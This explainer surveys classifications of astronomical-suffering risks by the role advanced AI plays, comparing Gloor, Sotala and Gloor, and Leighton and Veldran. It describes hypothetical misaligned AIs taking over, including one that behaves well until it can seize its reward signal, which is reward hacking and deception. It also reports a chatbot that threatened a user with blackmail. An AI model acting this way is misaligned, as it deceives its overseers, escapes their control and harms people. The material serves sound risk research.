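# Classifying suffering risks by the role advanced AI plays in them

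## What is a suffering risk, and why sort such risks by the part AI plays?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility that the future will contain severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The idea grew out of research on humanity's long-term future and on very capable AI, which usually focuses on the risk of extinction. S-risk researchers worry about a future in which enormous numbers of minds exist and many of them suffer terribly.

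Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one that would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that ...". Their argument that so much suffering could exist is mostly arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If only one mind in a billion around one such star led a hellish life, there would be 10^16 hellish lives, more than a million for every person alive today. This is an estimate of what might be physically possible, and nobody knows whether anything like it will happen.

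Factory farming does not meet this threshold. By 2020, people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Even so, *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count animal agriculture as an s-risk that has already happened, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. By 2023, Gloor had changed his definition to count an outcome as an s-risk only if its suffering is significant relative to expected future suffering.

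### Worse than extinction

Some outcomes may be worse than everybody dying, and Sotala and Gloor get to this claim by starting with one person. Someone can die. Someone can also suffer torture for a long time, with no chance of rescue, and then die, and most people would say that this is worse. Bostrom had already sorted risks by how many people they touch and how bad they are, so that extinction stands to humanity roughly as death stands to one person. His chart had room for a "hellish" severity beyond death but no concrete outcomes in it. Sotala and Gloor filled the column in:

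| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Extended torture, then death |
| Global | A thinner ozone layer | Extinction | A global hellscape |

The personal row has some data behind it. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority rated incontinence, life on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Most of these judgements were made in advance, as Sotala and Gloor concede, but some people in countries that allow voluntary euthanasia have also chosen to die in such conditions. The global row is an analogy, and it needs an extra step because a civilisation has no single life that goes well or badly, and its members fare differently.

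Sotala and Gloor count lives, scoring a predominantly happy life +1, a predominantly unhappy one −1, and a life that never begins 0. If 60 of every 100 people are unhappy and 40 are happy, the score is −20, which is lower than an empty world's score of 0. They call a negative total a net suffering outcome. It might be temporary, since later generations could be happy enough to bring the total back up. If the total stays negative over everyone who will ever live, they call it a pan-generational net suffering outcome. The obvious way for this to happen is lock-in, where the world enters a state that lasts for a very long time and things never get better.

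They also describe an astronomical suffering outcome, in which only a small fraction of people suffer hellishly but the population is so large that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Such an outcome meets their definition of an s-risk even if nearly everybody else is flourishing. Whether it is worse than extinction depends on one's ethics. Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, so they might accept it in exchange for a much larger amount of happiness. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture would not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risks, meaning risks that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently wreck its prospects. That fits the hellscapes better than it fits a galaxy where most people are happy and a small fraction suffer horribly.

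The scoring is also crude because it gives −1 to both a life of torture and a mildly unhappy one. It can show that a world is worse than nothing, but it gives little indication of how much worse.

### Superintelligence, principals, alignment, singletons

Four terms come up constantly in arguments about AI and s-risks, and one of them misleads almost everybody at first.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system would, for example, do better science than any laboratory and negotiate better than any diplomat. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses a broader definition that includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Arguments about s-risks mostly require the stricter definition, because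 they depend on an AI that nobody can stop.

A principal is the person, group or institution whose wishes an AI is built to serve. The word comes from economics, where an employer is a principal and the employee who acts on her behalf is her agent (LaCroix, 2026, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*). An AI can have several principals at once. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, names three for it: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users.

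"Aligned" is a misleading term. An aligned AI pursues what its principals want. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines this by motive, so an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. In his example, an assistant who buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned, even though she prefers oranges. Christiano explicitly treats working out which thing is right as a separate problem. Usage varies, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some definitions in the literature are incompatible with each other. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its makers or operators intended. Since scientists still know little about what goals today's systems have, if any, researchers in practice settle for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

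None of these definitions requires that the intention be decent. An AI that a secret police force builds to find dissidents, and that finds them, is aligned with the secret police. An aligned AI could therefore bring about an s-risk, although readers may assume otherwise because some researchers have used "aligned" for AI that reliably pursues beneficial goals. LaCroix argues that one always has to ask for whom a system is aligned. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system have the least say in correcting it. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) make the same point about whole societies, arguing that an AI that faithfully served our present values would also preserve our present moral blind spots.

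A misaligned AI, by contrast, pursues goals that its makers did not intend. There have been small real cases of unintended AI behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". It is unclear whether the chatbot had anything that could be called a goal, so this is better evidence of unintended behaviour than of unintended goals.

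A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine as possible examples. The agency must be able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, so a government of all Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom says singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A bad one is especially dangerous because it lacks two limits on the damage from a bad state: neighbours that can invade and places its people can emigrate to. He also thinks a singleton might be stable forever, which makes it one of the clearest routes to lock-in. Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely way for a singleton to form any time soon.

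### Sorting by mechanism

The best-known way to sort s-risks is Baumann's, which divides them into three classes by how the suffering comes about. It is not specific to AI.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of someone pursuing a goal. The efficient way to reach the goal causes a lot of suffering, and they are indifferent to it or unwilling to accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming has this structure, and the s-risk would involve similar suffering on a vastly larger scale, perhaps with digital minds (minds that run on computers) in place of the animals.

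Agential s-risks come from agents who mean to cause harm. Baumann discusses sadism, hatred of an outgroup and the desire for revenge as motives. An example would be a dictator who uses future technology to punish his enemies without end.

Natural s-risks can occur without a powerful agent. Animals in the wild go hungry, fall ill and get eaten, and if wild animals like ours lived on very many planets, their total suffering could be astronomical. If humans spread wildlife to those planets, Baumann would call it an incidental s-risk, even though the animals' lives might be exactly the same, because his scheme depends on whether an agent brought the suffering about.

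Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses. He warns that vivid examples tend to draw attention away from other possibilities, and says his list might cover only a small fraction of s-risks.

### What changes when AI's role does the sorting

In one scenario from the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, a future power forces astronomical numbers of digital minds to do the computing for an interstellar civilisation, and they suffer as they work. This is an incidental s-risk because the suffering is a side effect of the computing that nobody wants.

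Advanced AI could play different parts in this case. It could be the cause, if an AI with goals that nobody intended creates the workers because they are useful to it. It could be the instrument, if the AI does exactly what its owners asked and the owners do not care about the workers. It could be the preventer, since a superintelligence with humane goals and the power of a singleton could forbid the arrangement. In that case, the workers suffer because no such AI exists or because it fails to act. Or advanced AI could be absent. The workers might be copies of human brains run by rival firms, each afraid that the firm with the gentlest conditions will go under.

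Baumann's scheme classifies all four versions the same way, but they need quite different responses. If the AI has unintended goals, the remedy is to change how people design and train AI. If the AI is obedient, making it more obedient does not help the workers, and the problem is the owners. If there are rival firms and no AI in charge, the remedy looks more like labour law. Agential s-risks divide in the same way, since they include both an AI that became vengeful in training and a vengeful dictator with a loyal AI. These differences are the main reason to sort s-risks by AI's role. Sotala and Gloor organised their paper around two of the roles, cause and preventer, and other authors have since drawn the lines differently.

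Timing is another reason to sort these risks by the part AI plays. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI that has goals will tend to protect them, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it already has. If such an AI also became dominant, its goals could stay in force for a very long time. People alive today may have some influence over the goals of the first such systems, but they have very little over how distant civilisations will treat their workers. The argument is theoretical and assumes that future AI systems will be agents with stable goals.

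Classifying suffering risks by the role AI plays in them could make AI look central because of the scheme's design. Baumann's warning about vivid examples applies here.

### Three tests for a classification

No s-risk has ever happened, so nobody can check a classification of them against past cases. One can still ask whether it covers every case, whether it puts each case in only one class, and whether a risk's class tells you what to do about it. Baumann's scheme is a useful first example, and later sections apply the same tests to the schemes based on AI's role.

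Sorting s-risks by whether an agent caused the suffering, and whether it meant to, covers the possibilities very well because every case must fall on one side or the other of each question. That is why Baumann can speak of "unknown incidental s-risks" before anyone has thought of one. A list of things an AI might do may leave cases out, and it needs a separate category for suffering in which AI plays no part, including natural s-risks. *Ad hoc* lists are common in the neighbouring field of catastrophic AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a number of them, with between two and six headings each, and finds their coverage and categories "fairly subjective".

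Baumann's scheme has more trouble keeping its categories distinct. If players of a game slaughter computer-controlled characters that are sentient, Baumann classes this as an incidental s-risk, because the players are after entertainment. Sotala and Gloor discuss the same game under technologies that enable cruelty, and describe characters who exist only to be hurt for the players' pleasure. The two classifications differ over what the player wants, and a real player may not know. Categories based on AI's role can overlap too. The AI Risk Repository, a database that *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes as holding 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications, sorts them partly by whether a human or an AI is the cause. If a dictator orders an obedient AI to torture prisoners, either could be called the cause.

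One test of a classification is whether it helps people decide what to do. Baumann mentions that s-risks could also be sorted by victim, into those that affect humans, animals and artificial minds. This is useful for noticing which victims people neglect, but knowing that the victims are artificial does not tell you whether to watch the AI, its owners or the market. *Risk Areas*, a guide to the dangers of advanced AI in general, instead groups dangers by what changes the remedy: misuse, misalignment, honest mistakes by the AI, and structural harms for which no single agent is at fault. For example, denying bad users access to a system helps against misuse but not when the system itself is the adversary. For s-risks, this test probably matters most, but it is also the hardest to apply, since nobody has ever prevented an s-risk and the proposed remedies are largely untried.

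## Which classifications by AI's role have been proposed?

At least three published schemes classify s-risks by the role AI plays in them. All three rest on argument and imagined cases, and they differ largely because they were designed for different purposes. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) wanted a way to choose between interventions. Sotala and Gloor (2017) wanted to show that vast suffering was likely enough to be worth working on. Leighton and Veldran (2026) wanted policymakers and AI developers to pay attention to suffering at all.

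### Whether the builders got what they wanted

Gloor argued that, barring luck, many things must go right at once for a first superintelligence to bring about a good future. The right group must build it, describe good values, and find a way to put them into a machine. They might also need the correct decision theory (the rules by which an agent chooses among actions), and they would have to guard against failures that are hard to foresee. But failures differ enormously in how much suffering they cause, so Gloor proposed that people who mainly want to prevent suffering should concentrate on avoiding the worst ones. He thought this would be easier than reaching one particular utopia, and few people were working on it.

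To find the worst failures, he sorted outcomes by how closely the AI's goals match what its builders intended.

In "controlled AI gone bad", they match exactly, and the trouble is that the builders chose badly. In the vocabulary of alignment, this is an aligned AI with the wrong principals, or with principals who have a blind spot. Gloor gives four examples:

- **Anthropocentrism:** the AI gives no weight to nonhuman minds, such as simulated animals or suffering subroutines (processes inside a larger AI system that can themselves suffer).
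- **Retributivism:** the builders want to punish some outgroup, as religious fundamentalists might want to punish sinners.
- **Uncooperativeness:** the AI maximises something like classical utilitarianism and makes no concessions to people with other values. It would rather avoid suffering, but not if that slowed down the creation of happy minds.
- **Libertarianism regarding computations:** the builders have the AI give every living human a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of the new owners enjoy hurting others.

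A near miss happens when builders who know the risks try to get things right but make a mistake. For example, the AI's goal might describe humanlike beings and the conditions that are good for them, but a programming error makes those conditions bad, and the AI then fills as much of the universe as it can with these "miserable creatures". Gloor also allows for "black swans", where the AI's concern for sentient minds is fine but its starting beliefs or its decision theory are faulty, with results nobody can predict.

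Uncontrolled AI has goals that its creators never intended, or at least never intended to shape the whole world. An AI that a firm built to manage warehouses would therefore count as uncontrolled if it took over the planet to manage warehouses better, even though the firm gave it that goal. Gloor lists three ways such an AI might create suffering. It might build workers and scientists that can suffer. It might run simulations of evolution, detailed enough to contain sentient animals, to learn about aliens or human psychology. It might also fight other superintelligences it meets in space. In each case, the suffering comes from the means the AI uses, and its final goal has nothing to do with sentient beings. The miserable creatures are different, because the AI's goal itself calls for them.

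Gloor recommends a different kind of remedy for each class. To prevent controlled AI gone bad, he recommends working on values by persuading people to care about animals and unfamiliar minds, encouraging people with different values to cooperate, and funding whichever AI project has the best values. To prevent near misses, he recommends solving the safety problems with the worst consequences first, so that further progress in safety does not turn a fairly harmless failure into a terrible one. For uncontrolled AI, he recommends finding out which approach to building AI leads to the most suffering when control fails, then developing methods of control or shutdown for that approach. He suggested that this might be reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or designs modelled on the brain.

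The pairing is not quite one to one, because a further group of Gloor's remedies, "graceful fails", applies to both near misses and uncontrolled AI. These make the outcome less bad once control has already failed. He expected them to be easier to arrange for near misses, because builders who are worried about mistakes will be open to a safety net, while people who build an uncontrolled AI may not see why they need one. He counts graceful fails and the targeted safety work as fail-safe measures, but not the work on values.

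Gloor credits the central idea to Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in unfamiliar kinds of minds. Gloor was then at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The institute had spent its early years asking whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for people who want less suffering. Gloor came to think this question mattered less than it had seemed, because some parts of the broad field of AI safety would help much more than others. He used his three classes to divide up the field. The paper's original subtitle was "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention", but a later version uses the weaker phrase "in favor of" such measures.

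### What a superintelligence could cause, and what it could prevent

Sotala and Gloor wrote for a wider audience. They say that a risk deserves work if it is severe enough, has a reasonable chance of happening and something can be done about it. Their classification is part of their argument about the second condition. It lists two kinds of ways vast suffering might come about: those a superintelligence could prevent and those it could cause.

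The preventable outcomes are the main addition to the 2016 scheme, in which every scenario begins with somebody building a superintelligence. Sotala and Gloor describe two kinds. In one, competition pushes everyone into arrangements that hardly anyone would choose, such as an economy of brain copies that work without rest because anxious minds are more productive. In the other, technologies that enable cruelty might let people keep criminals alive for endless punishment. A superintelligence could prevent almost all of these outcomes if it became a singleton with the right values. Sotala and Gloor say these outcomes "occur naturally", but they don't mean natural s-risks in Baumann's sense, since people cause most of them.

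The outcomes that a superintelligence could cause fall into three groups. Suffering subroutines are the workers and other subagents that it builds to carry out its plans. Mind crime, a term from Bostrom, is the mistreatment of minds that an AI simulates or creates, whether to study them or to use their pain as a threat against someone. In flawed realization, also Bostrom's term, the AI's goal gets human values mostly right but contains a flaw that drastically changes the result, which is close to Gloor's near miss. Such a flaw could arise if an AI learned human values from the historical record and gave too much weight to the wrong ones. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorian doctors who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams.

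Much of this is the 2016 material, rearranged. Sotala and Gloor say in a footnote that the section reprints Gloor's earlier work, and they credit him with the pathways listed under suffering subroutines and mind crime. Gloor had sorted by how well the builders controlled the AI, but the new groups depend on where the suffering minds come from, so cases from one old class could fall into several new groups.

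An earlier classification listed anthropocentrism as one way a controlled AI could go bad. The 2017 classification lists it twice, because an AI that gives weight only to humans might mistreat its workers or the animals in its simulations. Uncooperativeness now falls under suffering subroutines. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives, and a utilitarian superintelligence acting on this estimate might build its colonising robots out of suffering subroutines if a kinder design took longer. Libertarianism regarding computations falls under mind crime, although the cruelty in that scenario comes from the human who owns the galaxy.

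Sotala and Gloor also credit the indifference pathway to Gloor, but none of the scenarios in his 2016 paper has that name. In this pathway, an attempt to align the AI fails, the AI places no value on avoiding suffering, and it creates suffering minds wherever they are useful. Gloor had described this as uncontrolled AI in general, so a whole class became a single pathway, which appears under both suffering subroutines and mind crime. The name "extortion" is also new. In that pathway, an AI in conflict with an opponent who hates suffering creates suffering minds to coerce that opponent. The closest scenario in 2016 was warfare between superintelligences, which is not among the 2017 pathways.

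The 2017 regrouping dropped the separate category, under retributivism, that the 2016 classification had for vengeful builders with an obedient superintelligence. It lists endless punishment among the preventable outcomes, as something people might do with better technology, and no pathway among the outcomes caused by superintelligence covers builders who want revenge and get it. The class of outcomes caused by superintelligence also no longer shows whether the fault lies in the builders' values or their engineering, the distinction Gloor had used to choose remedies.

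The new groups do make it easier to see what we would need to know about the minds themselves. If even simple algorithms can suffer, an AI with no regard for suffering might create huge numbers of suffering subroutines just by doing its work. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, these subroutines might be much rarer. Sotala and Gloor recommend research on this question, and the answer matters whether the AI that creates the subroutines is obedient or out of control.

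Their first recommendation, though, is general work on alignment, which applies to the risks on both lists. Most people don't want vast suffering, so Sotala and Gloor expect a superintelligence aligned with human values to avoid creating it and to try to prevent others from doing so.

### Who is in charge of the AI, and what it values

The 2026 scheme comes from people interested mainly in government. Jonathan Leighton directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering* (2026) he argues for organising policy around that aim. David Veldran is a doctoral student in moral and political philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh and works with the Center for Reducing Suffering. The centre similarly argues in *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* that people working on AI governance have dealt with security, fairness, economic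 disruption and existential risk but have paid comparatively little attention to suffering.

Many writers on AI risk divide it into misalignment and misuse. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a misaligned AI with general abilities could cause a catastrophe and that an aligned one could enable humans to cause one. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Leighton and Veldran keep both categories and add a third.

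Human misuse includes governments using AI for surveillance, repression and punishment. It also includes companies using it to make factory farming more efficient or to sell addictive products, and small groups using it to make biological weapons. Uncontrolled misaligned AI might exploit humans as a resource, retaliate against them, or hurt them to keep them compliant. Leighton and Veldran also list an AI that eliminates all sentient life out of supposed benevolence.

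The added category is uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Nobody can direct such an AI any longer, and it has absorbed the values of the society that made it, which never gave priority to preventing suffering. It might stop moral progress by locking in the status quo. It might also expand factory farming, spread wild animals and their suffering, or copy human lives that contain severe, chronic pain.

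Leighton and Veldran call this category overlooked, and the legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates their point. It classifies AI by whether it is aligned and whether humans control it. It treats aligned AI outside human control as benign because such AI "behaves in ways that enhance human welfare". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the paper defines aligned AI as good for people, while Leighton and Veldran think it may share human faults. It is also substantive, because a future in which AI greatly enhances human welfare could still have factory farms on many planets.

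The s-risk researcher Gloor had already described one case in this category, anthropocentric superintelligence, in 2016. He classed it as controlled AI, however, because he defines "control" differently from Leighton and Veldran. For Gloor, builders control an AI if they succeed in giving it the goals they want, even if nobody can stop it afterwards. For Leighton and Veldran, humans control an AI if they can still direct it. If builders gave a superintelligence their own values, which ignored animals, and it then ran the world on its own, Gloor would call it controlled and Leighton and Veldran would call it uncontrolled.

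The 2026 lists also cover much more than s-risks, because Leighton and Veldran write about large-scale suffering in general. Unemployment and invasive workplace surveillance fall far short of astronomical suffering, and an AI that killed everyone would cause extinction rather than astronomical suffering. Only some of the listed scenarios, such as expanded factory farming and mass digital suffering, could meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk.

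They recommend prioritizing the prevention of suffering in AI governance and development, assessing how AI systems affect suffering, keeping responsible human control over AI, and cooperating internationally on the basis of compassionate values. They do not assign these recommendations to particular classes. Human control is relevant to the two classes of uncontrolled AI, but it helps against misuse only to the extent that the humans are responsible.

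| | Gloor (2016) | Sotala and Gloor (2017) | Leighton and Veldran (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the class | How closely the AI's goals match its builders' intentions | Whether a superintelligence causes the suffering or could prevent it, then where the suffering minds come from | Whether humans control the AI, and whose values it has |
| Classes | Controlled AI gone bad; near misses; uncontrolled AI | Preventable: bad incentives, cruelty-enabling technologies. Caused: suffering subroutines, mind crime, flawed realization | Human misuse; uncontrolled misaligned AI; uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values |
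| Typical scenarios | Punishing an outgroup; miserable creatures; simulated evolution | Overworked brain copies; suffering robot workers; an AI that learns cruel values | Repression; retaliation by an AI; factory farming on a larger scale |
| A class for AI as preventer | No | Yes | No |
| Purpose | Choosing interventions | Showing that s-risks are likely enough to work on | Changing AI policy and development |
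| Main remedies | Better values; targeted safety work; graceful fails | Alignment with human values; fail-safe methods; research on suffering | Suffering assessments; responsible human control; international cooperation |

### One company and its digital workers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also counts suffering digital workers as an s-risk, and the three schemes classify them differently. Suppose a company owns the most capable AI in the world, and the AI does whatever the directors ask. They ask it to run their businesses as cheaply as possible, and the businesses grow until they make up most of the economy. The AI staffs them with digital minds. Minds that feel distress when they fall behind work a little faster, so the AI builds them that way, though the directors never asked for suffering or checked whether there was any.

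In Gloor's scheme, this is controlled AI gone bad. The AI has the goals its directors wanted, and the closest pathway is anthropocentrism, because those goals leave out unfamiliar minds. His remedy is to change the values that go into the AI, either by persuading the directors that digital workers matter or by supporting a rival project whose founders already think so. A backup goal, one of his graceful fails, would help only if excessive suffering were one of the conditions that trigger it, and directors who never thought to ask about suffering are unlikely to have included that condition.

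Sotala and Gloor would classify the workers as suffering subroutines, because the AI built them to do its work. If the company had instead bought copies of human brains and rival firms had forced it to overwork them, the case would belong with the bad incentives that a superintelligence could prevent. For workers that the AI builds, they would recommend finding out which processes can suffer. They also mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds motivated by different degrees of pleasure, without pain. Their general remedy, alignment, works here only if it means alignment with humanity, because this AI is already aligned with the company.

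Leighton and Veldran's scheme classifies the case as human misuse, and their list includes an almost exact match: companies creating suffering in AI systems "as a by-product of other objectives". But digital suffering as a by-product also appears in their third class. If the directors lost the ability to stop the AI, and it went on pursuing the goals they had given it, the case would move from human misuse to uncontrolled AI with flawed values. The workers would notice no difference, but a government's orders to the directors would no longer achieve anything. Before the loss of control, the government could require the company to assess whether its workers suffer, and shut the company down if they did, although a company that runs most of an economy might be hard to regulate even then.

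If the AI had instead never obeyed the directors and had built the same workers in pursuit of a goal nobody intended, Gloor would move the case to uncontrolled AI. His remedy would change from moral persuasion to technical work on control. Leighton and Veldran would move the case to uncontrolled misaligned AI. Sotala and Gloor would still class the workers as suffering subroutines and would change only the pathway, from anthropocentrism to indifference. The 2016 and 2026 classes would therefore be more useful to someone deciding whether to lobby the directors or hire engineers. Research into which processes can suffer could help the workers in either case, but if the AI is uncontrolled, the research would have to reach its builders before they lost control.

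## How could an AI pursuing goals nobody intended cause vast suffering?

An AI could cause vast suffering even if none of its goals had anything to do with suffering. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips can't suffer, but making them would take mines, factories, spacecraft and an enormous amount of planning, and some of the machines doing this work might be able to suffer. Any such suffering would result from the AI's indifference, not from cruelty or an attempt to threaten anyone.

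Most of the case for this is theoretical, supported by analogies with animals. The exception is a group of experiments from 2026 that tested for something like pleasure and pain inside language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### From a goal to a workforce

Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and computing power. Gloor therefore expects nearly any powerful AI to find it useful to colonise space, whatever its ultimate goal.

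Even a tiny goal might have this effect. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always become slightly more certain that there are ten, perhaps by building better instruments and counting again. It gains nothing by stopping, so it continues. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

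The same guide quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a very intelligent robot need not want to take over the world. He is right that intelligence doesn't come with a lust for power, but the paperclip AI would gather resources without one, because they help it make paperclips. The scenario does require an AI that pursues its goal without ever deciding that the result is good enough. People rarely behave that way, and nobody knows whether future AI systems will.

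An AI that had taken over the Earth would need help running it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik imagines robots of many shapes, virtual scientists who study physics and chemistry, and digital engineers who plan how to begin colonising the solar system. These workers might all feel nothing, but if some could suffer, an AI indifferent to their suffering would use them whenever they worked even slightly better or used slightly fewer resources than the alternatives.

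Even a little concern about suffering might prevent much of it. Gloor considers an AI that wants to fill space with happy minds but is willing to compromise with people who want less suffering. He suggests it might avoid most of the suffering in its workforce and simulations by giving up no more than, say, 15% of the happy minds, though that number is a guess. An indifferent AI that makes paperclips wouldn't give up even one to reduce suffering.

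### The evolution of pain

The main reason to expect robot workers to suffer is that animals do. A wide variety of species feel pain or something like it, and a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of it. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain probably evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way of doing so. If so, a superintelligence designing workers might also use pain to guide their behaviour.

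A robot that repairs factories for an AI on a planet with frequent rockfalls would have to notice when a rock had crushed its arm, stop what it was doing, protect the arm until it could fix it, and remember not to stand there again. In animals, pain helps with all of this. Tomasik thinks that a robot using similar algorithms might plausibly feel something like stress and fear. Unlike an animal, the robot would have a designer who wanted it to sacrifice itself when that helped the AI, and who might switch off its fear in battle. Even then, he suggests, a sufficiently intelligent robot could feel anguish at failing in its task.

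These workers might also have few pleasures to make up for their pains. Sotala and Gloor base this on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's proposal that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escaping or attacking, while positive ones encourage open-ended activity like play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would want its workers to respond correctly to problems, but it might not want them to accumulate friends and resources of their own.

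This applies a hypothesis about human emotions to minds that may be very unlike ours. Tomasik is inclined to think that pleasure and pain work better together than either does alone, in which case the workers would have some of both. The claim that the AI would be unlikely to sympathise with them seems firmer. Human empathy evolved among creatures who raise children and depend on each other, and an AI with no rivals would do neither.

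### Mind crime

An AI might also cause suffering just by thinking. To predict how people would react to a plan, it could simulate them, and a detailed enough simulation of a frightened person might itself be frightened. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime".

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, lists several ways an AI with unintended goals could cause vast suffering. It might model individual people, or whole alien civilisations that it suspects exist. The most efficient program for an internal task, such as allocating memory, might turn out to be self-aware. The AI might also test possible new versions of itself, each of them conscious, and delete the ones it rejects.

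The worry about modelling people is that a model good enough to predict someone might itself be a person, even if it isn't the person being modelled. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI looking for the model that best explains everything humans do, including their talk of having experiences. The best model of him might be a program that, if asked, would sincerely answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to be conscious.

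The AI would not need a grand purpose to make models like this. Even reading a toaster oven's instructions involves working out what their writer meant, so ordinary problems might lead a powerful AI to model minds. It could also run many models of each living person. Yudkowsky thinks the harm could be orders of magnitude greater than all human tragedy so far, but he adds that it would not be an astronomical disaster, because humanity could still have a future among the stars. Suffering on that scale might meet Sotala and Gloor's original definition of an s-risk, but probably not Gloor's later one, which compares the suffering in an outcome with all the suffering expected in the future.

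The AI might also run many simulations of evolution to estimate how likely it is to meet rivals, and these could be far larger. Any sentient animals in them would suffer as wild animals on Earth do. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the AI might not remove this suffering even if it could, because doing so would take effort and make the simulations less accurate.

Tomasik has estimated how much suffering a typical rogue AI might cause, using arbitrary units and numbers he calls made up. He assigns 20 units to workers and other subroutines, 80 to experiments and simulations, perhaps 10 to strange projects that humans would consider crazy, and 100 to the chance that the AI finds a way to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting. The last item is nearly half the total, and there is no evidence that such a thing is possible. The comparison between the first two is more useful, because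 it shows that Tomasik, who has thought about the question for years, is more worried about the AI's research than about its labour force.

### Why a modest goal might be worse

Gloor argues that a less greedy AI may lead to a worse outcome than a greedier one, and credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument depends on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative you give up when you use a resource for something.

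A paperclip maximiser has a use for every atom. If it turns a planet into a computer that simulates possible enemies, it loses the paperclips it could have made from the planet, so it will build the computer only if it expects to end up with more paperclips overall. Gloor uses the term "paperclip protector" for an AI whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. This AI has no other use for the planet, so it loses nothing by building the computer and will do so if that makes the paperclip even a tiny bit safer.

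An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each AI controls 1,000 units of matter and faces unknown threats that could destroy everything it has. If it spends *x* units on computation, such as research, planning and simulations of possible enemies, its chance of surviving is *x* / (*x* + 10). The maximiser turns the remaining 1,000 − *x* units into paperclips, choosing *x* to maximise the number it can expect to keep, which is (1,000 − *x*) multiplied by its chance of survival.

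| Units spent on computation | Chance of survival | Units of paperclips the maximiser can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 768 |
| 90 | 90% | 819 |
| 190 | 95% | 770 |
| 490 | 98% | 500 |
| 990 | 99% | 10 |

The maximiser does best by spending about 90 units on computation. Beyond that, it gives up more paperclips for the extra safety than the safety saves. The protector cares only about the middle column, which keeps rising, so it spends all 1,000 units on computation. If 1% of the computation contains suffering minds, the maximiser creates 0.9 units of suffering and the protector creates 10, about eleven times as much.

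The example leaves out any suffering in the maximiser's factories. If 1% of the matter used for paperclips also contained suffering minds, both AIs would create 10 units of suffering, and the difference would disappear. So Gloor's conclusion depends on paperclip-making involving fewer minds than research and planning do. Tomasik gives some reason to believe this. He thinks setting up factories on unfamiliar planets would take intelligence, but running them might involve simple machines repeating the same steps, with a few supervisors. The AI would probably still devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to science and strategy.

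The protector might also use its spare matter to build thick walls, which can't suffer, or it might consider 90% safe enough and stop there. Either way, it would cause much less suffering than in the example.

Gloor thought the argument mattered in practice because some AIs that people might build could behave like protectors. A reinforcement learner that came to care only about its reward signal might seize control of the signal and set it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Keeping the signal at its maximum takes very few resources, and everything else could go into guarding it. A clever system might behave well until it was able to take over, and only then seize the signal. Gloor therefore singled out reinforcement learning for safety work, on the assumption that modest goals do lead to more suffering. But a system trained with rewards may not end up caring about the rewards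 themselves, so this concern depends on what training produces.

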